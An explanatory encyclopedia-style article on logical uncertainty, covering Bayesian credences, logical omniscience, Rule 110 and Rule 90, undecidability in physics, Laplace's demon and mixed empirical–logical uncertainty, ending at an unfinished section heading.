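# Logical uncertainty: knowing a description of the world but not what follows from it

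## What is logical uncertainty?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. A chess player who knows every rule may have no idea whether White can force a win from the opening position. The rules determine the answer, but she hasn't done the calculation needed to find it, and no further fact about the world would help her. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have asked how a person in that position ought to reason, and whether she can have degrees of belief about the answer, as a bettor does about a horse race. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to the theory of computation.

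*Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, opens with the example of a box. A ball goes in at the top, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (a contraption that does something trivial by a long chain of needless steps), and drops out of one of two chutes. Suppose two people want to know which chute it will be. Ann does not know which machine the box contains. Her uncertainty is empirical, which Soares and Fallenstein call "environmental", because she does not know which description of the box is true, and unlimited reasoning alone would not tell her. Ben has the blueprint and understands every lever in it, but his uncertainty is logical because the chain of steps is too long for him to work out where the ball will emerge. Ann and Ben might well both offer even odds on the left-hand chute.

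*New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) notice releasing the paper, gives a software version of the lever example, in which a reasoner knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. For example, a short program could search all possible proofs of fewer than a googol (10^100) symbols for one that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the prime numbers, and then print "found" or "not found". A competent programmer could understand the whole program, but nobody can currently tell which of the two outputs is logically impossible. Cases like this explain why *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, offers "uncertainty about computations" as another way to think about logical uncertainty.

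*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which an agent is certain of a unique mathematical description that picks out her universe, consisting of the true physics and the initial conditions. In terms of Ben's example, the box is the whole universe and the blueprint is complete and correct. The agent has no empirical uncertainty left, but she is still unsure of most of the description's consequences because she can work them out only very approximately. An agent far smaller than the world can be in this position, since the laws and the starting state may take up little room even though the history that follows from them is enormous.

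### The basic terms

A *world-description* states the laws and the starting state that together fix everything that happens in a world. For example, a world might contain only a single whole number, which starts at 27 and changes once a second. If the number is even, it halves, and if it is odd, it triples and then goes up by one. Starting the number at 28 instead would give a different world-description with the same laws.

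A statement is a *logical consequence* of others if it cannot be false while they are all true. "After two seconds the number is 41" is a logical consequence of the description, since 27 becomes 82 and 82 becomes 41. "The number at some point exceeds 9,000" is also a logical consequence, though few people could tell from reading the description. The number reaches 9,232 after 77 seconds and 1 after 111 seconds.

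A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who traces the first ten steps by hand reaches 214 and might then have a credence of 0.1 that the number will ever exceed 9,000. That credence is sensible even though the number is certain to exceed 9,000. An agent's *prior* is the set of credences it holds before taking account of new evidence or proofs. If Ann has narrowed the box's contents to two machines and has no reason to favor either, her prior assigns 1/2 to each.

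*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

The probability that a fair die shows six is 1/6. Given that it shows an even number, the probability is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

*Bayes' rule* follows from this definition and gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

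P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The term P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is the *likelihood*. Suppose one of Ann's two machines sends every ball to the left and the other sends each ball left or right at random with equal probability. She drops a ball in and it comes out on the left. The likelihoods are 1 and 1/2, and the overall probability of a ball on the left was 3/4, so her credence in the always-left machine rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After another ball on the left, it rises to 4/5.

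Bayesian epistemology turns these formulas into a theory of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two formal rules. The first is that rational credences must be *coherent*, which means they obey the laws of probability. The second is that an agent who learns something new must revise her credences by conditionalization, as Ann did with her two balls. Her new credence in H must equal her old conditional probability of H given what she has learned.

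*Logical omniscience* is being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of. A logically omniscient agent who hears the rule and the starting number 27 is immediately certain that the peak is 9,232, without tracing the steps. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits the logician Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem of logical omniscience in his 1962 book on the logic of knowledge. The problem arises in formal systems where anyone who knows a statement also knows everything it implies, even if they know or accept nothing else. Real people fall short of this, and so does Ben. Demski and Garrabrant nonetheless call the property "rather core to classical Bayesian rationality", since people usually use "Bayesian" to mean an agent who knows the consequences of all its beliefs. Ben therefore can't be a Bayesian in this sense, though Ann can.

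### Credences about settled questions

People without logical omniscience still hold credences about mathematics, and often good ones. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asked for the 10^100th digit of π and supposed that most readers would give a credence of about 1/10 to each of the ten possible values. The digit is fixed, not random, and mathematicians have not even proved that π is normal in base 10, which would guarantee that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run. Yet 1/10 seems right, and it would seem foolish to offer odds much longer than 9 to 1 against a 7.

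Yuan's other example is the probability that some very large and complicated number N is prime. The prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, suggests a credence of about 1/ln N before any tests of divisibility. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230. If the last digit then shows that the number is odd, the credence doubles to about 1 in 115. This quick calculation changes the credence without any new observation of the physical world, and more calculation would eventually move it to 0 or 1.

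Working mathematicians change their minds about conjectures in less tidy ways. In a reply to Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quoted the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman has since proved. Experts had reached no consensus on whether it was true until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture and produced evidence for the broader one. They then came to believe the Poincaré conjecture too, although Morgan thought Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it. Their change of opinion was reasonable even before there was a proof, and a theory of logical uncertainty would have to explain why.

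### Vagueness and rival logics

Fuzzy logic also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but as degrees of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* presents it as a logic for vague statements such as "Petr is young". Someone who knows Petr's date of birth and has unlimited computing power may still judge that statement to be half true. In contrast, the 10^100th digit of π is either odd or even, so a credence of 0.5 that it is odd measures a person's uncertainty about the digit.

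Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, whereas the probability of a compound statement depends on more than the probabilities of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* illustrate this with the probability of sun at noon and rain at midnight. The same is true of the digit of π. If "odd" and "even" each have credence 0.5, then "odd and even" must get 0, while "odd and odd" must get 0.5. The parts have the same values in both compounds, so no formula that uses only those values can give both answers.

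Some philosophers hold that vagueness is itself a form of ignorance, and that Petr stops being young at a precise age that nobody knows. On that view, credences do apply to vague statements. But people are missing a fact about the meaning of the word "young", and they may not be able to deduce it from what they already accept.

Logical uncertainty also differs from doubt about which logic is correct. Take the question of whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can ever be rational. A short proof starts from √2 raised to the power √2. If that number is rational, the answer is yes. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives exactly 2, so the answer is still yes. A student who accepts classical logic but has never met this argument may be logically uncertain about the question, and reading the argument resolves her uncertainty. An intuitionist, who rejects the general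 principle that every statement is either true or false, can follow each line and remain unconvinced, because the argument never establishes which of its two cases holds. (Other proofs of the theorem do satisfy intuitionists.) The intuitionist's doubt is about the rules of inference, which Ben accepts but has not finished applying.

### Where the problem came from

Logicians were assigning probabilities to the sentences of formal languages by the 1950s and 1960s, but the usual assignments give every provable sentence probability 1, so they describe a logically omniscient reasoner. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). That theory, of which Savage was one of the main developers, treats probabilities as an individual's own degrees of belief. He observed that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have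 to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year. He thought the problem about π was "entirely general", since it affects what follows from a person's knowledge as much as pure mathematics. He proposed letting probabilities range over whatever the person has not yet ruled out, which was a larger change to the theory than an allowance for the effort of thinking.

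Haim Gaifman, a logician who had worked on probabilities for formal languages since the 1960s, returned to the question in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), eleven years before the box example. He distinguished two obstacles to judgement: an agent may lack information, as Ann does, or lack the capacity to deduce what its information implies, as Ben does.

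The later work concerns reasoners that are part of the world they model. Demski and Garrabrant introduce it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any particular game he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than the environment and made of the same stuff, and she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so she can never work out everything that follows from her own beliefs.

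Soares and Fallenstein cared about such reasoners because an artificial system that considers rewriting its own code has to judge the behavior of a program that it can read but cannot work through completely. They also thought that nobody could establish whether a practical system reasons well in that situation without first having a theory of what good reasoning is.

In 2015 they judged that no satisfactory theory existed. The problem remains difficult, but it now has a prominent candidate solution in logical induction, a 2016 proposal in which credences behave like market prices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the problem for programs that can read one another's source code. Such a program may search, up to some limit, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Levine counts logical induction as one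 answer. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find "no fully satisfying framework" for studying computable priors over arithmetic, meaning priors whose values some program could always work out. Their view is compatible with Levine's, because logical induction revises its credences day by day as proofs come in, whereas Mercier and colleagues want a single assignment of probabilities that is in place from the start.

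## How can an agent know the laws and the starting state and not know what happens?

Even a very short description of a world can have consequences that take a very long time to work out. To find out what happens much later, an agent has to apply the laws again and again unless there is a shortcut, and it is often hard to tell from the laws whether there is one.

### Two rules for a row of cells

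A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, step by step. Each cell's new state depends only on its own state and the states of its neighbors. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each is either 0 ("dead") or 1 ("live"). A rule then needs just eight entries, one for each combination of left neighbor, cell and right neighbor. These are the entries for Rule 110:

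| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lower line, read as a binary number, is 01101110, which is 110 in ordinary notation. The numbering is Stephen Wolfram's, as *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains. If the row starts with one live cell and every other cell is dead, the first six steps go like this:

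```
step 0    0000001
step 1    0000011
step 2    0000111
step 3    0001101
step 4    0011111
step 5    0110001
step 6    1110011
```

At step 3, for example, the middle of the three live cells has live neighbors on both sides, so it dies (111 gives 0). The dead cell just to the left of the group comes alive (001 gives 1).

The value of a single cell after t steps depends on three cells in the row before, five in the row before that, and so on back to 2t + 1 cells in the starting row. Computing it by direct simulation therefore takes 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2t − 1) = t² updates. For a billion steps, that is 10^18 updates, or about 32 years at a billion updates a second. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, direct simulation of a d-dimensional automaton generally takes on the order of t^(d+1) steps on a serial computer and about t steps on a parallel one.

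Rule 90 looks no simpler. Under it, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbors is live now. A single live cell produces 1, then 101, then 10001, then 1010101. This is Pascal's triangle with a 1 for every odd number and a 0 for every even number, because each entry in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of its two parts is odd. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the start therefore has the value

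C(t, (t + x)/2) modulo 2,

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the k-th entry in row n of the triangle (counting from zero). Cells for which t + x is odd, or which lie more than t places away, are dead.

The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd exactly when the binary form of n has a 1 everywhere the binary form of k does, so there is no need to compute the coefficient itself. A billion has 30 binary digits, so one comparison of 30 digits replaces the 10^18 updates. For n equal to a billion, k = 512 meets this condition and k = 511 does not, so after a billion steps the cell 999,998,976 places to the left is live and the cell two places further left is dead. The shortcut also works for a more complicated starting row, because each live cell produces its own triangle and the triangles add up modulo 2. Only 8,192 cells of the starting row can affect any one cell a billion steps later.

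The formula for Rule 90 follows logically from the rule, but somebody still had to find it. A person could know both eight-entry tables by heart and not know that one of them has this formula.

### What calculation costs

Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 110, which is weak evidence that none exists. But the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some calculations have no fast method. The proof sets a time limit and constructs a program D that takes the text of any yes-or-no program, runs that program on its own text until the limit, and then gives the opposite answer. D needs only slightly more time than the limit. Suppose a program F always gave the same answers as D but finished well inside the limit. Given the text of F, D would run F on that text and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that their answers always match. So F cannot exist, and no program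 can compute D's answers much faster than D does.

The theorem rests on no unproved assumption, but it does not by itself show that predicting Rule 110 is one of the slow problems. The main result about Rule 110 is that predicting it is P-complete, which *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) credits Turlough Neary and Damien Woods with proving. P is the class of problems that a serial computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation.

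P-completeness matters mostly for parallel computers. With one processor for each cell, a computer can predict Rule 110 in about t steps. A large speed-up would reduce this to some power of the logarithm of t, such as its square, which is about 900 for a billion steps (using base 2). If this were possible for Rule 110 with a reasonable number of processors, a similar speed-up would be possible for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that, though nobody has proved it impossible.

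*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes the stronger claim that finding a cell of Rule 110 "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". But modest shortcuts exist. For instance, a programmer could make a table that lists every possible block of 24 cells and what its middle 8 cells become after 8 steps. The table has about 17 million entries, and each lookup moves 8 cells forward by 8 steps, which cuts the work roughly 64-fold. The billion-step problem would still need about 10^16 lookups.

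Other shortcuts give up some detail. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* groups neighboring cells of Rule 110 into "supercells" and looks for simpler rules that the groups obey. Some sequences of cells can appear only at the start or in the first few steps. One of them, for groups of 13 cells, cannot occur after step 12. Anyone who knows this can say at once that the sequence will be absent at step one billion, but most questions about that row remain as hard as before.

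Small changes to a rule can also remove a large shortcut. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) covers "freezing" automata, in which cells can change in only one direction. For example, a live cell might never die. Parallel computers can predict every one-dimensional freezing automaton very quickly. But the paper extends one of them, which uses majority votes among neighbors, to a two-dimensional grid, and prediction becomes P-complete.

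The same difficulty occurs in simplified models of physics. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves that prediction is P-complete for two models in which particles move and collide on a grid, and lists sandpiles and certain models of magnets among the earlier examples. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* proposes defining a physical system's complexity as the time, memory or other resources needed to predict it. By that definition, two worlds with equally short descriptions can differ greatly in complexity.

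### Questions without a general method

The amount of computation required can keep an agent from finding out what happens at a particular step. Other questions don't specify a step, such as whether a row will *ever* settle into a repeating pattern. There may be no general method for answering these, however much time the agent has.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The first program would therefore be wrong about the second.

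Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is *Turing-complete*, which means that it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* describes how the starting row encodes both a program and its input, and how the cells settle into a state that repeats forever if the program stops. No method can tell for every starting row whether the cells will settle this way, because such a method would solve the halting problem. If the program stops, an agent running Rule 110 will eventually find out, but if it never stops, she can't learn that by waiting.

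An automaton that can run any program is not necessarily slow to predict over a fixed number of steps. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) distinguishes the two properties. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, some automata can carry out any computation, but only very inefficiently. Their behavior over unlimited time is therefore undecidable, even though they lack the efficiency that makes predicting Rule 110 P-complete.

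*Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) points out that a problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances. Whether one particular starting row settles is therefore a decidable question, because either a program that prints "settles" or one that prints "never settles" answers it correctly. But the agent doesn't know which program is correct, and no general method can determine this for every starting row.

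Physicists have also found the halting problem in models of matter. One example involves the *spectral gap*, the energy a quantum system needs to move from its lowest-energy state to the next one up, which strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) considered a square lattice in which every site follows the same rules and interacts only with its nearest neighbors, so at most three finite tables of numbers describe the whole system. For each whole number n, they constructed a system that has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal computer stops on input n, and no gap if it runs forever. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every system of this kind whether it has a gap.

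Cubitt and colleagues link whether a computation ever stops to how a lattice's energy changes as the lattice grows. The lowest-energy state contains a pattern of squares with sides of 4, 16, 64 and so on. Along one edge of each square, the quantum state holds a record of the same computation, which runs for as long as the square has room. A record in which the computation stops has slightly more energy. If the computation eventually stops, every sufficiently large square adds energy, and the total grows with the lattice. They then couple this lattice to a second system without a gap, so that the growing energy opens a gap in the combined system.

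They acknowledged that their models are highly artificial, that each site needs an enormous number of possible states, and that nobody knew whether the result would hold under small changes in the interactions. The result also applied only in two or more dimensions until two of them and two other colleagues extended it to one dimension in 2020. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) studies models with a symmetry that the original models lacked.

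Fluids are a more familiar example. In 2016 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested building a computer out of a moving fluid to attack open questions about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity (internal friction). Several teams then found Turing-complete flows for fluids without viscosity. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the first steady Turing-complete flows for fluids with viscosity. In these flows, a particle released at a point that encodes a program and its input will enter a particular region if and only if the program stops with a particular output. The velocity at each point never changes, yet there is no general method to predict where a particle will eventually go. However, the flows exist on certain curved three-dimensional spaces, and the construction may have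 to distort their geometry considerably.

A still newer result concerns fluids under an external force. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes nine closely related manuscripts in it. For any program and input, they give a recipe for a smooth force that acts on a fluid initially at rest, in a box whose opposite faces join up. A marked particle reaches a fixed region if and only if the program stops. *What the Machine Invented* rates the work as incremental, and reports computer-checkable proofs for the lemmas but not for the main paper. The method also starts from the desired flow U and sets the force to whatever the equations then require:

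f = ∂U/∂t + (U·∇)U − νΔU,

where ν is the viscosity. Because the designer can tailor the force to the program, the result reveals more about what elaborate stirring can do than about a fluid left to itself.

*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) adds that the definition of Turing-completeness used for fluids differs in important ways from the formal definition of emulating a universal machine. Still, the question of where a particle goes is undecidable as long as the particle reaches a given region if and only if the corresponding program stops.

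### Infinite systems and perfect precision

A natural objection is that real systems are neither infinite nor perfectly precise. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports one version of this objection, that the undecidability result for the spectral gap is meaningless because a computer can in principle calculate the properties of any finite quantum system.

Physicists usually study large materials by simulating small samples of increasing size and extrapolating. In some of the models that Cubitt and colleagues constructed, each sample looks gapless until the lattice reaches a threshold size, at which a gap of 1 appears. No algorithm can calculate this threshold from the description of every such model. So there is no general guarantee that a sample is large enough to extrapolate from, even though every sample is finite.

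If the world is finite, every question about what happens in it is decidable, but the answer may take too much computation to find. A deterministic world with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so it must begin to repeat itself within 2^M steps. An observer with enough time and memory could follow it until it did, and could then answer any such question. But a world with only 300 bits has about 10^90 possible states, more than any real agent could survey.

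The objection about precision is stronger. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) notes that the usual way to fit a computer with unlimited memory into a bounded physical space is to encode its memory in a real number. A longer memory requires more decimal places, and the slightest disturbance wipes out the later ones. The survey records a "folklore conjecture" that undecidability disappears in realistic, noisy systems.

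In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied computable systems confined to a bounded region of finite-dimensional space, and how much of its time such a system spends in each part of the region in the long run. There may be no way to compute this for a system without noise. They proved that adding a small random displacement at every step makes it computable for almost every size of displacement, even though the noise makes the next few steps harder to predict.

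Even then, the computation can be very long. Braverman and colleagues found that a noisy system of this kind has roughly the computing power of a computer with limited memory. The amount of memory depends on how many states remain distinguishable despite the noise. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) reports the same connection. A computer with limited memory can still take an extremely long time to finish.

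The argument from noise is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find an undecidable puddle. It has less force against logical uncertainty, because a world-description leaves no room for random displacements. Rule 110 needs unlimited space but no precision, because its cells are exactly 0 or 1. Braverman and colleagues name a computer with unlimited storage as an exception to their conjecture that noise destroys non-computability. Undecidability also differs from *chaos*, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow rapidly. As *Biological arrow of time* (2024) observes, exact knowledge of the starting state removes the problem in a chaotic system but leaves an undecidable question undecidable.

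### Laplace's demon

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now usually called Laplace's demon, for which "nothing would be uncertain". The demon's foresight depends on three premises: the laws and the state of the world at one time fix the world's state at every other time; the demon knows those laws and that state in full; and it is "sufficiently vast" to analyze the data.

*On the calculating power of Laplace's demon (Part I)* (Longley, 2006) uses *metaphysical determinism* to mean that each starting state allows only one history, whether or not anyone can discover it. In symbols, for every starting state s₀ there is exactly one lawful history h whose state at the starting time is s₀. Longley's logical and computational determinism also require a way to deduce or compute that history. Rule 110 satisfies the metaphysical claim. Whether the demon can answer every question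 about Rule 110 depends on the kind of analysis Laplace's third premise allows it.

Limited computing power and undecidability are both problems for the third premise. David Wolpert and Jenann Ismael instead give the demon unlimited computing power and ask what happens if it is part of the world it predicts.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts from the set U of all histories that the laws permit. The paper treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an *inference device*, which consists of two functions on those histories. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question posed to it, and Y(u) is its answer, either yes (1) or no (−1). Let Γ(u) be the value in history u of some fact about the world, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device *infers* Γ if there is a way to ask it about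 each possible value that guarantees a correct answer. Formally, for each possible value γ, there must be a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x, the answer is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some Γ it cannot infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it reliably answers "Will you answer no?" correctly, but both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. The question need not mention the device openly. If the laws are deterministic, the histories in which the device says yes at 11 o'clock lead to some set of possible states of the world at noon. Whether the noon state will lie outside that set is formally a question about the whole world at noon.

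The second theorem concerns two devices, Bob and Alice, and assumes that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is *not* answering yes. If Bob is right, his answer is the same as hers, but if Alice is right, their answers are opposite. They can't both be right, so the two devices cannot infer each other. A team of demons doesn't escape the first theorem, because the whole team counts as one device.

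These results require few assumptions. They hold even in a finite world without chaos, even if the device can solve the halting problem, and even if it answers after the event. Wolpert calls the proofs almost trivial. But the first theorem guarantees only that each device has at least one question it can't answer, and a second device might be able to answer it. The results rule out a demon inside the world that can answer every question about it, but leave open whether a demon inside the world could predict the weather or the stock market perfectly.

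Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, starts from a physical machine. Imagine a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, and then flashes the other. The puzzle has four premises:

1. The world is deterministic.
2. Its laws allow someone to build such a *counterpredictive device*.
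3. Its laws allow a *natural oracle*, a part of the world that can predict every future event from its knowledge of the past.
4. The oracle has to reveal its prediction to the device before the device acts.

The box flashes red if the oracle predicts green and green if it predicts red, so the oracle fails on a question it should have been able to answer. The second premise is hard to deny, since a counterpredictive program takes only a few lines of code, and the fourth just describes the experiment. The oracle could escape failure if something went wrong every time anyone tried the experiment, such as a fuse blowing in the box, but that would depend on an arrangement of the starting state that ordinary local laws do not require. Ismael therefore rejects the third premise.

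Her reason is that no part of a world can learn the world's total state. In Newtonian physics, any list of past events leaves open the possibility that something not on it will change what happens next. The list determines the future only if it is complete, and collecting more facts can't establish that it is. Relativity strengthens the point because nothing travels faster than light. Whether the box flashes red tomorrow may depend on a signal that is now half a light-day away, which nobody near the box can know about yet.

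That argument is about how an agent could come to know a complete description of the world, so it doesn't apply if the agent already has one, as in the case that Demski and Garrabrant describe. (Having one isn't absurd, because a program can contain a copy of its own text.) But the oracle still can't announce a correct prediction. To predict the box, it must know what it is going to announce, and whatever it announces will be false. It could work out the correct answer if it kept that answer private.

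A prediction can affect its own subject and still be correct, as long as it stays true after people react to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong. If the builders followed the map instead, any map would be accurate. A traffic forecaster may be able to find a travel time that remains correct once drivers have heard it. The red and green box is designed so that no prediction can remain correct in this way.

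### Inside and outside the world

Wolpert's theorems and the problem with predicting Ismael's box both depend on the prediction being an event in the world it describes. Someone outside that world can write "green" in a notebook without the box receiving it. Ismael calls prediction from outside "straightforward" for anyone who knows the laws and the total state, which is true if the outsider has unlimited computing power. An outsider with an ordinary computer still has to run 10^18 updates of Rule 110, and no program can determine, for every starting row, whether it eventually settles. Computing time constrains any reasoner with limited resources, and undecidability constrains any reasoner that follows an algorithm, whether they are inside the world or outside it.

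The obstacles are also independent in the other direction. The physicist Seth Lloyd uses the halting problem to explain why people can't generally know their own decisions before making them. Ismael replies that solving the halting problem wouldn't help, because people who simulated their own decisions could use the result as a reason to decide otherwise.

The time a calculation takes is also a more serious obstacle for an agent inside the world. An outsider can wait as long as she likes for the result. An agent inside is only a part of the world and can carry out fewer updates per tick than the whole world does, so if she had to simulate all of it step by step, she would fall further and further behind. Unless she found a shortcut, she would finish her prediction for tomorrow only after tomorrow was over.

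## How does it differ from not knowing the facts?

Uncertainty is logical if a person could remove it by reasoning for long enough, without making mistakes or observing anything new. Ben's uncertainty is logical because he could follow the ball through his blueprint to the correct chute. Ann's is empirical because she couldn't learn which machine was in the box by reasoning alone.

The test needs some care when no finite calculation is sure to give an answer. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes an example from the logician Kurt Gödel, the claim that for each n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π is not 0. If the claim is false, a search will eventually find a long enough run of zeros. If it is true, the search will never end, and there may be no proof either. The uncertainty passes the test only if "unlimited reasoning"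 includes finishing infinitely many checks. MacFie avoids this difficulty by considering only questions that some program can answer, since a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation would have no defined outcome.

### A mixture of the two

Most people's uncertainty is partly empirical and partly logical. Carla knows that the box holds one of two deterministic machines, M1 or M2. She has the blueprints of both but has not traced the path of the ball through either. Her credence is 0.7 that the box holds M1 and 0.3 that it holds M2. From a quick look at the blueprints, her credence is 0.6 that M1 sends the ball left and 0.2 that M2 does. If she regards these questions as unrelated, her credence that the ball will come out on the left is

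0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48.

If Carla opens the box and recognizes M1, her credence in "left" rises to 0.6, and if she recognizes M2, it falls to 0.2. In either case she knows which machine it is, but she still has to guess what it does.

If she leaves the box shut and traces both machines on paper, there are four possible results. Both machines may send the ball left (probability 0.12) or both right (0.32), and in either case she knows the answer without knowing which machine is in the box. If only M1 sends it left (0.48), her credence in "left" becomes 0.7, which is her credence that the box holds M1. If only M2 does (0.08), it becomes 0.3.

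| What Carla does | Her credence in "left" afterwards | Her chance of naming the right chute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Opens the box | 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Traces both machines | 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0 | about 0.83 |
| Does both | 1 or 0 | 1 |

The last column assumes that she names whichever chute she then thinks more likely. In every row, her possible later credences average 0.48 before she does anything, so she can't expect either kind of inquiry to raise her credence in "left". But tracing the machines would help her more than opening the box. She can't tell this from the figure 0.48 alone, because someone who knew for certain which machine was in the box might also have a credence of 0.48 in "left", and would learn nothing useful by opening it.

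### Cards, seeds and calculators

Poker involves both kinds of uncertainty. In Texas hold 'em, each player makes the best five-card hand she can from her two hidden cards and five shared cards on the table. Not knowing an opponent's hidden cards is empirical uncertainty. Once they are face up, anyone who knows the rules can find the best of the opponent's 21 possible hands by reasoning alone, so any remaining uncertainty about which is best is logical.

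A player can also have both kinds of uncertainty before her opponent's cards are turned face up. With all five shared cards on the table, the opponent could hold any of 990 pairs. If the player considers them equally likely, the probability that she is losing is the number of pairs that beat her divided by 990. She could count those pairs, but at the table she has to estimate, so she is logically uncertain about which probability her evidence supports.

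Even in a deterministic world, people watching a coin toss are empirically uncertain about how it will land. *Logical Uncertainty* observes that air currents and muscle movements fix the result, but the people watching don't know the exact state of the air or the thrower's arm, and thinking harder would not reveal it. The uncertainty would be logical for the agent Demski and Garrabrant describe, who is certain of a complete description of the world. But if the world's history contains many tosses that look the same to her, she also has to know which one she is watching. Philosophers call doubt about this *self-locating* uncertainty. It is neither empirical nor logical, because she may still have it when she knows which description is true and everything that follows from it.

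A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long list of numbers that look random. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can be only logically uncertain about the list. Suppose a gambler knows the program, which prints simulated coin tosses, but not which of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds it was given. Before the first toss, her uncertainty is partly empirical. She then watches 40 tosses. A wrong seed has about one chance in 2^40 of matching all of them, so the chance that any wrong seed matches is only about 1 in 256. The tosses she has seen therefore almost certainly determine the seed, and with it the 41st toss. If she has not searched through the seeds, her credence in heads is still 1/2, but her uncertainty is now almost entirely logical, because she could almost certainly calculate the next toss from what she already knows.

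Observation can also answer a logical question. Suppose a student wants to know whether the millionth digit of π is odd. She starts with a credence of 1/2 and consults a calculator that she believes gives the right answer 99 times in 100, whichever answer is right. It displays "odd", so her credence rises to 0.99. Her new credence depends on what she saw on the screen and on an empirical belief about the calculator. Her uncertainty was still logical, because reasoning alone would have been enough to remove it. The same is true if she asks a mathematician, or if Ben gives up on the blueprint and drops a ball into the box.

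The forum discussion *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* describes tests that check whether a number N is prime by using a randomly chosen smaller number. A prime always passes. If N is composite (has smaller factors), at least three-quarters of the numbers below it would make it fail, so it passes 50 tests with probability at most 4^−50, or about 8 in 10^31. Someone who started with a credence of 1 in 230 that a number near 10^100 was prime would, after it passed 50 tests, have a credence below 2 in 10^28 that it was composite. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to Ann's two balls, even though the random picks are physical events and the question is purely mathematical.

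### Chaos

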